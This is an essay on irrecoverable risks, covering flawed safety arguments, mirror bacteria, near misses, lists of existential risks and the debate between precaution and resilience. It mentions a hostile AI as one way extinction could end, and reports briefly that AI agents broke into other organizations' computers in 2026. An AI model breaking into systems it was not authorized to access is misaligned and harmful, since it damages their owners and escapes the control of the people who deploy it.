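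One in a thousand may even be too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, where a slip can kill a patient, about 1 or 2 percent of drug doses are wrong. Some mistakes are slips in calculation, like the confusion of units that led to the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. Others, like the one behind Castle Bravo, come from leaving something important out of a model. A theory may also be incomplete. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which produces additional heat.

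Physicists had made a similar safety argument for an earlier accelerator in New York State, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. They put the chance that it would turn the earth into strange matter at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 percent.

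The argument turned out to be flawed because it relied partly on the survival of the earth and stars without allowing for selection effects. Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this five years after the collider started running. They corrected the argument and calculated that the yearly risk was below one in a trillion.

So the original argument was flawed, but its conclusion about the collider's safety still held. Likewise, an engineer's mistake in proving that a bridge will stand does not make the bridge likely to fall. The hardest thing to estimate is therefore the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues agree that nobody knows this chance for the LHC, so they ask how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If people would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, it would have to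 be below 0.15 percent. They think it would be too bold to assume this without further argument. A physicist could answer that even 0.15 percent is a high probability to assign to a disaster that nobody has any positive evidence for.

The method does not forbid every action that cannot be proved safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but without a plausible way for that to happen, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster. Atmospheric ignition was different because Teller had identified a mechanism. Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were only a 10 percent chance that they were right, a report's risk estimate of one in a billion should still rise to about one in ten million.

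People can reduce the danger of a flawed argument by finding a second, independent one. If two arguments each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. Physicists who analyzed the LHC, for example, argued that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. They also argued that if black holes did not evaporate, and could quickly swallow the earth, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The second argument also relies on physics that might be mistaken, but it does not assume that black holes evaporate. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations and a "red team" try to show that the danger is real.

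### Mirror life

More recently, biologists have advised against building mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made from the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium could be extremely dangerous. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) called for broad discussion of what to do, and a 299-page technical report accompanied it. Immune systems often recognize invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also leave it alone. If it escaped from a laboratory, it might spread through people,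 animals and plants with little to stop it.

Several of the 38 had considered creating mirror organisms a long-term goal until their own analysis persuaded them of the danger, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They thought mirror life was at least a decade away and would need large investments. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that it could become possible within 10 to 30 years.

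Other bodies took up the warning in 2026, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), a Russian-language report from kz24.news. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that the consequences could be catastrophic. In July the research organization RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone from creating mirror life, and on September 28 specialists met at the National University of Singapore to discuss the problem. The Straits Times describes proposals for international rules, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and limits on research that aims at mirror life.

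Few scientists who speak publicly about mirror organisms defend building one. In *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, Ireland (2026) repeats the synthetic biologist John Glass's remark that "pretty much everyone agrees" that doing so is a very bad idea. Scientists disagree more about how great the danger is and how much research to restrict. They have studied mirror molecules for decades, and some of these molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Proposed restrictions generally leave this work alone. According to kz24.news, British government advisers noted that a mirror bacterium's structure might help it evade the immune system but also make ordinary cells harder to infect.

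The argument for danger could therefore be wrong, as could an argument for safety. Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, and nobody will if people heed the warning. If the scientists are too cautious, people lose whatever a whole mirror organism could have offered beyond mirror molecules, but they can change their minds later. If the critics of the warning are wrong and someone builds a mirror bacterium, it may be impossible to remove it from the environment.

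Mirror life is about as good an example as we have of people rejecting a dangerous idea before trying it. The scientists who might have built it understood enough biology to predict the danger, and they published a warning while the technology was still years away. It is too early to say whether everyone else will listen. Asking people to wait for strong evidence of safety also creates a problem, because the most direct way to get that evidence would be to make mirror life.

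### Learning from near misses

People can sometimes learn how likely a disaster is from near misses. Suppose a disaster happens only if three safeguards fail together, and each has an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing on any occasion. All three will fail about once in a million occasions, but exactly two will fail, which is a near miss, about 300 times as often. After 10,000 occasions, people would expect about three near misses and would probably have had no disaster. If they had counted thirty, they would have good reason to think the safeguards were less reliable than they had believed, or tended to fail together.

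Ord and colleagues suggest checking a theory of large disasters against smaller ones, if it also predicts how often those should happen. This works only if the small and large disasters have similar causes. We might use years of minor laboratory accidents to estimate how often microbes escape, but we could not use them to predict how a mirror bacterium would spread.

People also have to interpret a near miss correctly. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several space shuttle flights before *Challenger* broke up in January 1986. Each of those shuttles had returned safely, and managers came to regard the damage as acceptable. The night before *Challenger*'s launch, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the seals might fail in cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died.

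*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the case to argue that the worse a possible disaster is, the less evidence people should need to take a warning about it seriously. Like most people who warn of unprecedented dangers, Boisjoly had no large statistical trials to support him. The obvious objection is that anyone could then stop anything by claiming that it might end the world. The paper replies that decision-makers should also consider who is raising the concern. That would have helped in Boisjoly's case, since he was an expert on the boosters, but it helps less when experts disagree or when the only people who understand a technology want to build it.

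### Organizations that cannot afford to fail

Some organizations do dangerous work every day and very rarely have a serious accident. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), the political scientists Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini called these high-reliability organizations and described what they and their colleagues had seen in American air traffic control, an electric power company and the Navy's aircraft carriers. Such organizations cannot rely on ordinary trial and error to deal with their most serious dangers, because a single failure could kill many people or end their work.

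La Porte and Consolini found that the staff trained constantly and watched one another's work. On a carrier, people follow rank and routine when things are quiet, but when aircraft are landing one after another, whoever knows most about a task tends to direct it. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing that looks unsafe. When air traffic is heavy, other controllers gather behind a busy colleague to look for trouble. These organizations also encourage people to report their own mistakes. In a story that researchers often retell, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the deck. Officers sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until someone found it, and they commended the sailor the next day.

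The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them, because their parts can interact unexpectedly and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, someone had left the backup water valves closed. Another valve then stuck open, while a light on the control panel indicated that it had closed. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Perrow thought that extra safety devices could make such systems harder to understand and so create new kinds of accident. He concluded that people should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

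Scott Sagan, another political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many alarming incidents in the archives, even though the case should have favored the optimists, since everyone knew what was at stake and no accidental nuclear war had happened. On October 25, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

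In another case, a safety measure could have caused a false alarm. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its radar station at Thule, in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked the station. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. Sagan pointed out that if the plane had hit the station and one of the bombs had exploded, commanders might have seen the same signs they expected from a Soviet attack. He also found that officers had reasons to hide or play down such incidents, so the organization often failed to learn from them.

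Defenders of high reliability can answer that people did catch these mistakes, as the officer at Volk Field did. Perrow's theory is also difficult to test, because it predicts that accidents will happen but not when, so long periods without one do not refute it. Still, Sagan's evidence makes it hard to believe that good organization was the main reason nuclear war didn't happen. The same fault could arm the fighters and send them down the runway, which means it could get past several safeguards.

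La Porte and Consolini's evidence is strong, but it comes from organizations that had already made many mistakes. Naval aviators and air traffic controllers learned to work safely over decades in which many aircraft crashed and investigators studied the wreckage. Their methods might reduce the chance of a first catastrophe elsewhere, since any organization can reward people for reporting mistakes. But the evidence does not show that people can become highly reliable without first surviving many failures.

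### When foresight can replace trial

Foresight works best when people can study the dangerous parts separately. Physicists can measure how nuclei react without setting off a bomb, and biologists can test how immune systems respond to single mirror molecules. Foresight is much harder when the danger appears only in the complete system, as in the accidents Perrow describes, or when a powerful AI may behave differently from the weaker ones that people have tested.

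The margin of safety also has to be large compared with the mistakes people commonly make. A margin of 1.6 alone would have been a poor reason to test a bomb. The argument against ignition was much stronger because only an absurdly large bomb would have made that margin matter. Where no large margin exists, people need arguments that do not all rest on the same assumption.

Critics need access to the argument and a chance to change the decision. Because of wartime secrecy, few people could check the calculations about the atmosphere, and most of those who could were working on the bomb. Boisjoly had the right information but could not stop the launch. The scientists who warned about mirror life could publish their reasons and invite anyone to criticize them while there were at least ten years left to respond.

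People must also be able to hold back once they have found the danger. This is relatively easy if only a few well-equipped laboratories could build the thing and most of its benefits are available another way. It is much harder if rivals are racing to build it or thousands of people could build it in private.

Even under good conditions, nobody can examine a danger that nobody has thought of. Three years before the first atomic test, Teller considered whether a bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. The designers of Castle Bravo, however, learned only from the explosion that lithium-7 would add to the bomb's yield.

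## Whether irrecoverable risks can be listed

If there are only a few ways humanity could lose its ability to correct its mistakes, people could try to list them all and deal with them one at a time. More careful study could then catch oversights like the one about lithium-7. But if new knowledge keeps creating new dangers, every list will leave some out, however carefully people compile it.

### The case for a short list

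The best-known list of this kind, in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, gives his own estimates of the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that does not act as its makers intend | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
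| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Ord warned readers not to treat these figures as precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying that their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude". Even as rough guesses, they are very uneven. AI and engineered pandemics together make up about 70 percent of the total, while nuclear war and climate change together make up about 1 percent.

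*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) mentions a 2015 report that gave probabilities from 0.00003 percent to 5 percent for different scenarios that could end in irreversible collapse. If the risks really differ this much, people could remove most of the danger by dealing with a few of them.

In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord reassessed four of his entries. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the world was on course to emit much less carbon than in climate scientists' worst scenario, and scientists had become more confident that a doubling of carbon dioxide would not cause extreme warming. He thought the nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire, and funding for work on arms reduction had collapsed. He saw large changes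 in both directions for pandemics and AI. None of the four figures had moved far, considering how roughly he had rounded them.

The top entries on the list kept their names, but the dangers they referred to changed. Ord's book concentrated on AI agents that pursue goals of their own. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which are not agents unless people build them into agents. Developers have since done so, and in 2026 some of these agents broke into other organizations' computers. Someone who had prepared only for the AI of 2019 might therefore have taken the wrong precautions, even though AI was on the list.

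The list may also be short because it is physically hard to kill everyone. People live all over the planet, and some go months without outside contact or have years of stored food. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a disaster would have to reach submarine crews, people in shelters and isolated peoples. It might do so if it were present everywhere, if people carried it with them, or if somebody hunted down the survivors, but otherwise only by extraordinary bad luck. Most disasters would not reach everyone. Ord knew of no scientific account of how a war with the nuclear arsenals of the time could lead to extinction, and he did not count Covid as an existential risk, though it may have killed more than 25 million people.

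This is a good argument about extinction, but it tells us less about a permanent collapse or tyranny, which many people would survive.

### The case for an open class

Ord did not think his list was complete. He rated the risk from man-made dangers that nobody has foreseen as high as the risk from engineered pandemics. The unforeseen dangers and his entry for other man-made risks together make up more than a quarter of the sum of his estimates.

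In 2002, Bostrom sorted existential risks into four categories and also put "something unforeseen" in every one, because he thought it would be foolish to be confident that people had already imagined every significant risk.

Comparing the two lists suggests that he was right. Bostrom tentatively ranked the deliberate release of self-replicating, bacteria-sized nanomachines first among the ways humanity could suddenly die out. Ord's table has no separate entry for this. Bostrom left out supervolcanoes because he thought them too unlikely to wipe out humanity, whereas Ord considered them a hundred times more dangerous than asteroids. Neither list includes mirror bacteria, which 38 scientists warned about more than four years after Ord's book appeared. But both lists include superintelligent AI and engineered germs, so they differ mostly on the other risks.

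A list from 1900 would have been much worse. Bostrom thinks that, apart from the impact of a large asteroid or comet, humanity probably faced no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century. A scientist in 1900 could have named asteroids, volcanoes and plagues, which make up about a thousandth of Ord's estimate of total existential risk. But nobody knew then that atomic nuclei could release energy in a chain reaction, or that people would one day be able to rewrite a virus's genes.

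Some later dangers were partly visible in the nineteenth century. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide increased. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, mentions that the novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 about the possibility of machines dominating humanity. But Butler could not have explained how anyone would build such machines, or what precautions to take.

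Popper gave a general reason to expect such gaps. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he argued that the course of history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that no scientific method can predict what people will come to know. Anyone who could work out a future discovery now would already have made it. A complete list of dangerous inventions would therefore have to include ideas that nobody has had yet.

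Deutsch makes a similar point in *The Beginning of Infinity* when he notes that people in 1900 had not thought of nuclear power, so they did not consider it unlikely. He regards forecasts of events that depend on future knowledge as prophecy, so he would presumably reject Ord's figure of 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks.

Popper's argument shows that nobody can describe every future danger in detail, but a useful list may not need that much detail. People sometimes know what an invention would do long before they know how to make it, as Butler did. They can also rule some things out, such as a weapon that acts faster than light, if current physics is correct. Ord's 1 in 30 can be read as a guess about how often serious surprises occur, rather than a prediction about any particular invention. The guess is very uncertain because people have been able to make weapons this dangerous for less than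 a century.

### Causes and endings

We may be able to list the ways an irrecoverable disaster could end even if we can't list everything that could start one. A fire can start from a candle, a lightning strike or a device nobody has invented yet, but an ordinary fire always needs fuel, heat and oxygen. Firefighters can remove the heat or the oxygen without knowing what started the fire.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify extinction risks by how they start, how they spread and how they reach everyone. A disaster may start naturally, through an accident, through malice or war, or because people do not know or do not care enough about the harm they cause. It may be enormous from the start, like an asteroid impact. It may also grow in one or two large steps, as when a few people in a chain of command start a nuclear war, or in many small ones, like an epidemic. Finally, they distinguish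 five ways it could cause extinction.

| Type of ending | How it causes extinction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquity | It is everywhere people could be | A deadly toxin throughout the atmosphere |
| Vector | People carry it with them | A lethal disease that takes a long time to cause symptoms |
| Agency | Somebody or something tries to reach everyone | A hostile AI |
| Habitat | The environment can no longer support people | Dust from an asteroid impact that prevents farming for many years |
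| Capability | Society permanently loses an ability it needs to survive | A collapse without recovery, followed by a disaster that an advanced society could have avoided |

The same cause can lead to different outcomes. In one of their examples, a false alarm starts a nuclear war, smoke blocks the sun and everyone starves. In another, a conventional war turns nuclear and some people survive, but they never rebuild, and a later disaster kills their descendants.

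Different causes can also lead to the same catastrophe. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) starts with what it calls critical systems, which are systems that would leave humanity much less able to survive in its current form if they were disturbed beyond a certain limit. These include the physical conditions for life, the human body and the food supply. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war could all block enough sunlight to ruin the food supply. A government that considered each danger separately might see little reason to develop ways of producing food without sunlight, but the three together give it a stronger reason. The same food would also help if something nobody had thought of blocked the sunlight.

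Avin and colleagues also use their classification to look for unfamiliar dangers. Researchers can pair each critical system with each way a failure might spread around the world, and ask what could cause that combination. Avin and colleagues accept that a complete list of global catastrophic risks "may remain beyond reach", and that even searching every combination would not rule out wholly unexpected events.

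A more basic reason to expect few types of ending is that an irrecoverable error, whatever its cause, must permanently remove at least one of the conditions for correction. Correction requires a noticeable trace of the error, a surviving corrector, the means and time to act, and a chance to repair the damage or try again. These conditions follow from what correction is, so new inventions cannot add to them.

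A list can easily be complete, however, if it is vague. For example, every disaster either kills everyone or leaves survivors, but knowing this doesn't protect anyone. A list of endings is useful only to the extent that it helps people prepare without knowing the cause.

### A pathogen, a collider and a tyranny

Such a list helps most with a danger like a new pathogen. Terrorists might release it, a laboratory might lose control of it, or it might evolve in an animal. In each case it would spread from person to person, and it could kill everyone only if people carried it to wherever the last survivors lived.

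People can prepare for a pandemic without knowing which pathogen will cause it. Ord describes machines that read all the DNA and RNA in a sample. If an unfamiliar sequence became exponentially more common in sewage samples, health officials might detect a pandemic before anyone had symptoms. Cleaner indoor air would hinder a wide range of airborne pathogens, including new ones.

These precautions could still fail against a strange enough pathogen. Ordinary sequencing relies on natural enzymes, which probably could not read the DNA of a mirror bacterium. Such a bacterium might also spread through wild plants and animals, so it would not need people to carry it. It would still fit one of the five endings, but not the one people had prepared for.

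The list of endings is almost no help with a collider accident. Physicists have speculated that an experiment might destabilize the vacuum of space and create a bubble of destruction that expands at the speed of light. This ending is easy to classify, because the bubble would reach everyone, but nobody could respond to it or survive it. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) generally want researchers to pay more attention to weaknesses in society, but they make an exception for disasters like this, which people can deal with only at the source.

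To avoid experiments that could cause an irrecoverable accident, people need to know which ones they are, so they need a list of causes. Bostrom noted that the accidents physicists had considered seemed impossible according to the best theories. He was more concerned about the ones they had not considered, because scientists keep discovering strange physical phenomena.

A permanent tyranny does not fit the five endings, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues limited their study to extinction. The closest entry is the loss of a capability. One of their examples is a social structure that cannot adapt to new circumstances and eventually dies out. But a tyranny might adapt well to droughts and epidemics while preventing any change in its own rule. It could also keep supplying food, water and electricity, and so need not damage the critical systems that Avin and colleagues list.

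A list of the ways correction could end therefore needs a sixth entry for lock-in, a social order that nobody can ever change. The possible causes Bostrom gives include a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world, and a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. People can see the value of being able to remove a government without knowing which of these will happen. But if they expected the danger to come from a dictator and it came from a movement they admired, they might not recognize it in time.

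### Disasters without a single cause

Some disasters may have no particular cause to list. Ord, quoted by Kasirzadeh, describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Liu and colleagues think researchers who look for such events miss "boring apocalypses", in which a society slowly succumbs to many interacting problems.

Existential risk can be analyzed as the product of an outside threat, a vulnerability in society that makes it more likely to succumb, and exposure, the extent to which the threat can reach that vulnerability. An earthquake, for example, is a risk only if buildings that would collapse stand in an earthquake zone. Historical studies of collapse suggest that even a small shock can bring down a society that is already weak enough.

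The weaknesses they list include the world's dependence on a few staple crops, which a single disease might attack, and security flaws in widely used computer chips. Some weaknesses are deliberate. Nuclear powers have kept missiles ready to launch as soon as a warning system reports an attack, which deters enemies but increases the danger of a false alarm. Intelligence agencies may keep quiet about flaws in important software because they hope to exploit them later.

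Repairing such weaknesses protects people against shocks they cannot identify in advance. But the weaknesses are also too numerous for a short list, and Liu and colleagues say their own tables are not comprehensive. They also count overconfidence in our ability to foresee risks as a vulnerability. A list may therefore make a government less safe if the government deals with a few famous dangers and assumes it has finished.

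Kasirzadeh makes a similar argument about AI. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, a very powerful AI causes an abrupt catastrophe. Under the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller harms, such as false information, cyberattacks, intrusive surveillance and lost jobs. These harms reinforce one another and weaken markets, democratic institutions and public trust, until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse. Researchers have mostly studied such harms separately from existential risk. A list of existential risks might omit the final shock, because a healthier society would have absorbed it.

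This could happen, as the gradual weakening of Viking Lander 1 suggests, but it is difficult to explain why the collapse would be irreversible. If Rodriguez is right that survivors would probably rebuild industry even after losing most of the population, broken markets and widespread distrust would not make the collapse irreversible. The damage would also have to destroy people's ability to rebuild, or leave them under a social order they could never change. Kasirzadeh leaves the task of locating the critical thresholds to other work, so we cannot tell from her argument how close we are to one.

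A list of individual disasters can also miss dangerous combinations of them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would have done so alone. They compare this to the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, which became so crowded that planes had to taxi along the runway, and two of them collided.

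Suppose people face twenty independent dangers, each with a 5 percent chance per century of causing a global catastrophe. They would survive any one catastrophe, but two in the same decade would kill everyone. The chance of extinction would be between 4 and 5 percent a century, but an analyst who considered each danger separately would conclude that none could cause extinction. Twenty dangers form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so people could not study every combination closely.

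Slow and combined disasters are a serious problem for a list of causes but not for a list of outcomes, because to be irrecoverable they still have to end in extinction, permanent collapse or lock-in.

### What an incomplete list costs

Gaps in a list of causes matter more the longer people hope to survive. Suppose humanity faces ten independent risks, each with a 1 percent chance per century of ending it. The chance of surviving a century is 0.99^10, or about 90.4 percent, so the hazard is about 9.6 percent per century and humanity can expect to last about ten centuries. The table shows what happens if people find some of these risks and remove them completely.

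| Risks that remain | Hazard per century | Expected survival | Chance of lasting 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 10 centuries | 0.004% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 20 centuries | 0.7% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 50 centuries | 13% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 100 centuries | 37% |
| 0 | 0% | no limit | 100% |

Removing the first risk adds only about one century to expected survival, while removing the ninth adds fifty. Removing nine of the ten risks makes humanity's expected survival about ten times as long. That gain is well worth having, but it does not provide lasting security, because the remaining constant hazard of 1 percent still adds up without limit. If nobody listed the tenth risk, people may wrongly believe they are safe.

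Ord's estimates are less even, so his largest entries matter more. Eliminating the dangers from AI and engineered pandemics would reduce the total risk in his table from about 1 in 6 to about 1 in 18. More than 90 percent of the remaining risk would come from unforeseen and other man-made risks. If the total stayed at about 1 in 18 every century, humanity could expect to last about eighteen centuries.

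A list of irrecoverable risks can be incomplete now, provided somebody recognizes each danger early enough to act. A list from 1900 could safely have left out nuclear weapons, as long as somebody added them before 1945. Szilard thought of the chain reaction twelve years before the first atomic test. But even an early warning may not be enough. Bostrom notes that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway.

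## Whether to prevent disasters in advance or build the strength to recover

If no list of dangers is complete, people could spend less on preventing particular disasters and more on their ability to recover from whatever happens. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky called these two strategies anticipation and resilience. He thought modern societies had come to rely far too much on anticipation, and that this made them less safe.

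### Trial without error

Days after the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) wrote *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* defending his earlier claim that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all. Some opponents of nuclear power wanted proof that a technology would do no harm before anyone used it. Wildavsky replied that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and later ones are safer because people found the faults by using the first. If nobody may try anything without knowing how it will turn out, nobody can try anything new, and the faults of existing technology remain.

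Wildavsky developed this argument into a theory of safety in a 1988 book. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) explains that the theory assumes people can never be certain what a new practice will do, and that the same practice often causes both harm and safety. A vaccine may injure a few people and protect millions, so a rule against all harm would also forbid the protection. Wildavsky therefore wanted to judge a practice by its net benefit. He also proposed a "rule of sacrifice", which holds that a whole system can stay stable only if its parts take risks and some of them fail. For example, an economy that lets badly run firms go bankrupt can adapt better than one in which the government rescues them all.

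Wealth and variety protect people even against unforeseen dangers. A country with savings, engineers and hospital beds can use them in an earthquake or an epidemic. Scarlett's obituary of Wildavsky, *In Memoriam*, cites his point that money spent on eliminating a remote risk is unavailable when something unexpected happens. In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky recommended that the United States use several sources of energy, so that the failure of one would not leave the country helpless. He would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry, and he noted that solar power might be vulnerable to a change in the climate.

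Wildavsky thought that anticipation could make disasters rarer but worse. Large organizations can afford expensive safety rules more easily than small ones, so small competitors disappear and everyone comes to depend on a few suppliers that all work the same way. When something unexpected happens, it affects them all, and society has already spent the money it needs to recover. Manheim has a similar worry about fragile systems, but blames the pursuit of efficiency more than the pursuit of safety.

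The letter describes the choice as one of balance, and recommends guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils. Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* is more one-sided. According to Short, it prefers anticipation only when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it, and otherwise recommends relying mainly on resilience. But this test leaves out how much people could lose. Nobody can predict when someone might release an engineered germ, so the test favors resilience, even if the germ would leave nobody to recover. Wildavsky does agree that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, which suggests that he would have made an exception.

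Wildavsky also argued that since society keeps getting safer despite new hazards, the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short points out that scientists discovered many of these hazards by monitoring public health, often with government support, and that their work helped lower death rates. So anticipation produced some of the safety that Wildavsky credited to trial and error. Short also doubts that companies reliably learn from mistakes when other people suffer the consequences. Even after Massengill's elixir, other firms didn't test their drugs until a new law made them.

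### Deutsch's answer to Rees

The British astronomer Martin Rees thinks civilization has only about an even chance of surviving this century. In an interview summarized by CSER, the research center he co-founded, he is less concerned about asteroids, whose odds are known and very low, than about human ingenuity. Answering him in a talk in Oxford, Deutsch (2005) agreed that civilization could fail. But he said that its survival would depend on whether people created the necessary knowledge in time, and that probability was the wrong way to think about its survival.

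Deutsch accepted that prevention is better than cure when people know what to prevent. But precautions cannot prevent problems that nobody has foreseen, so people also need to be good at fixing things. If doctors studied only how to avoid injuries, they could do little for a patient who had already been punched on the nose. On global warming, he likewise said that researchers should put more effort into lowering the temperature or living with a higher one, because cutting emissions would be very expensive and would only postpone the problem. Here he separates preventing from fixing too sharply, because cheaper solar power prevents emissions, and people had to create new knowledge to make it cheap.

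In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* that Bizcommunity quotes, Deutsch defines blind pessimism as "avoiding everything not known to be safe". He also rejects blind optimism, or acting as if one knew that nothing bad would happen. In *The Bright Side*, an extract from the same book, he counts the precautionary principle among the forms of pessimism that have existed in almost every society.

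He told Walker, more boldly, that slowing discovery down, which Bostrom's urn seems to support, is a recipe for the destruction of civilization. He thinks each harmless discovery reduces the number of dangerous ones that remain, because people who know more can cope with more. He especially values fundamental science because it can protect people against dangers they do not yet know about. He pointed out that several other human species are extinct, and that nature or other people destroyed nearly every past civilization. Too much scientific knowledge has never destroyed a civilization, and a little more knowledge of hygiene or irrigation could have saved many of them.

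The history supports Deutsch on plagues and droughts, but it is weak evidence about new weapons. No civilization before 1945 had nuclear weapons, so none could have destroyed itself with them. Some of the civilizations he mentions also fell to invaders with better ships and guns, so other people's knowledge harmed them. Fundamental science can create dangers as well as defenses. The physicists who studied the atomic nucleus in the 1930s were not looking for a weapon, but their work helped make one possible.

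Deutsch also argued that only a few people want to destroy civilization, while many more could work on countermeasures. That helps if the countermeasures are ready in time, and he conceded that people are not doing enough to prepare for artificial pandemics. In their debate *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*, Deutsch and Rees (2015) agreed on more than their reputations might suggest. Rees was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics. If he is right, people might learn what they need to know and still fail to act on it.

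### When special precaution makes sense

Deutsch and Wildavsky mainly criticize a strong precautionary principle, which forbids anything not shown to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects it too. He points out that doing nothing can also be dangerous, so anyone who applied the principle consistently would have to reject every option. But he and several other writers defend narrower precautionary principles for cases in which a mistake would be final.

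The philosopher Hans Jonas gave an early argument of this kind in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He observed that evolution proceeds by small steps, none of which puts everything at risk, so it can continue despite countless mistakes. Modern technology advances in large steps, which leave little time to correct mistakes. He concluded that when the survival of humanity is at stake, people should give more weight to a forecast of doom than to a forecast of great benefits. In his view, people may take enormous risks to escape a terrible evil, but not to improve a tolerable life.

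Jonas's rule is less helpful when either choice could lead to disaster. Asteroid deflection, for example, could prevent an impact or cause one. Deutsch told Walker that Carl Sagan opposed developing it because it could cause one, but that he thinks people should develop it faster. To decide whether to develop it, we have to ask which disaster is more likely, and the rule cannot settle that.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad when certain conditions hold. He takes three of them largely from John Rawls: people have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that these outcomes must be realistic, so that a critic cannot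 block a project merely by imagining a disaster.

Mirror bacteria seem to meet these conditions. Nobody can estimate the danger precisely, biologists have described a realistic way for it to arise, and mirror molecules could provide most of the medical benefits without the bacteria. An untested vaccine during a deadly pandemic would not meet them, because people would care a great deal about the lives it might save.

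In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein argues that people should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open when a harm is irreversible. If a harm would be catastrophic, they should take it seriously even when it is unlikely, and may buy a margin of safety. In both cases they still have to consider what the precaution costs and what risks it creates. He warns that "irreversible" can apply to almost anything, since even a precaution uses money or years that nobody can get back. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* adds that if a government directs all technological development, its mistakes may last a long time, because no independent group will be working on a remedy.

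In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), the risk writer Nassim Taleb and his colleagues argue that weighing harms against benefits makes no sense when the possible harm is ruin, because someone who keeps taking even a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined. They apply their principle only to irreversible harms that could spread through a whole system. In such cases, they would require anyone proposing an action to show that it is safe. They would judge nuclear power on a limited scale by ordinary risk management, because a nuclear accident usually does local damage. They would apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which they fear could spread and damage ecosystems irreversibly.

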